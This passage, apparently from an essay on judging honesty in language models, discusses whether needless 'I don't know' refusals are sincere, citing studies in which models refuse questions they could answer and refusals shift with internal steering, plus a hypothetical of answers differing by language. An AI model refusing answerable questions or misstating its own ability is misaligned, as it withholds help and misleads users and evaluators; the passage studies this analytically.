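It is harder to say whether a needless "I don't know" is honest. After learning new facts, some of Fu and colleagues' models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right. A refusal based on that judgement is sincere in that it matches the model's assessment of itself, but by Yona and colleagues' standard it is unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer every time. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found that adjusting a network's internal state could suppress refusals as easily as induce them. A refusal may therefore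 reflect how readily the model refuses, and be weak evidence of whether it could have answered.

If belief is divided, a model may be sincere each time it contradicts itself. For example, a model might always place a museum in one city when asked in English and in another when asked in Bulgarian. Its confident answers would pass Yona and colleagues' standard in each language, because repeated answers in that language never conflict. If an evaluator mixed equal numbers of answers from both languages, two picked at random would conflict half the time, and the same wording would look overconfident. The evaluator would be right that the model is unreliable about the museum, but wrong to conclude that it had lied in either language.
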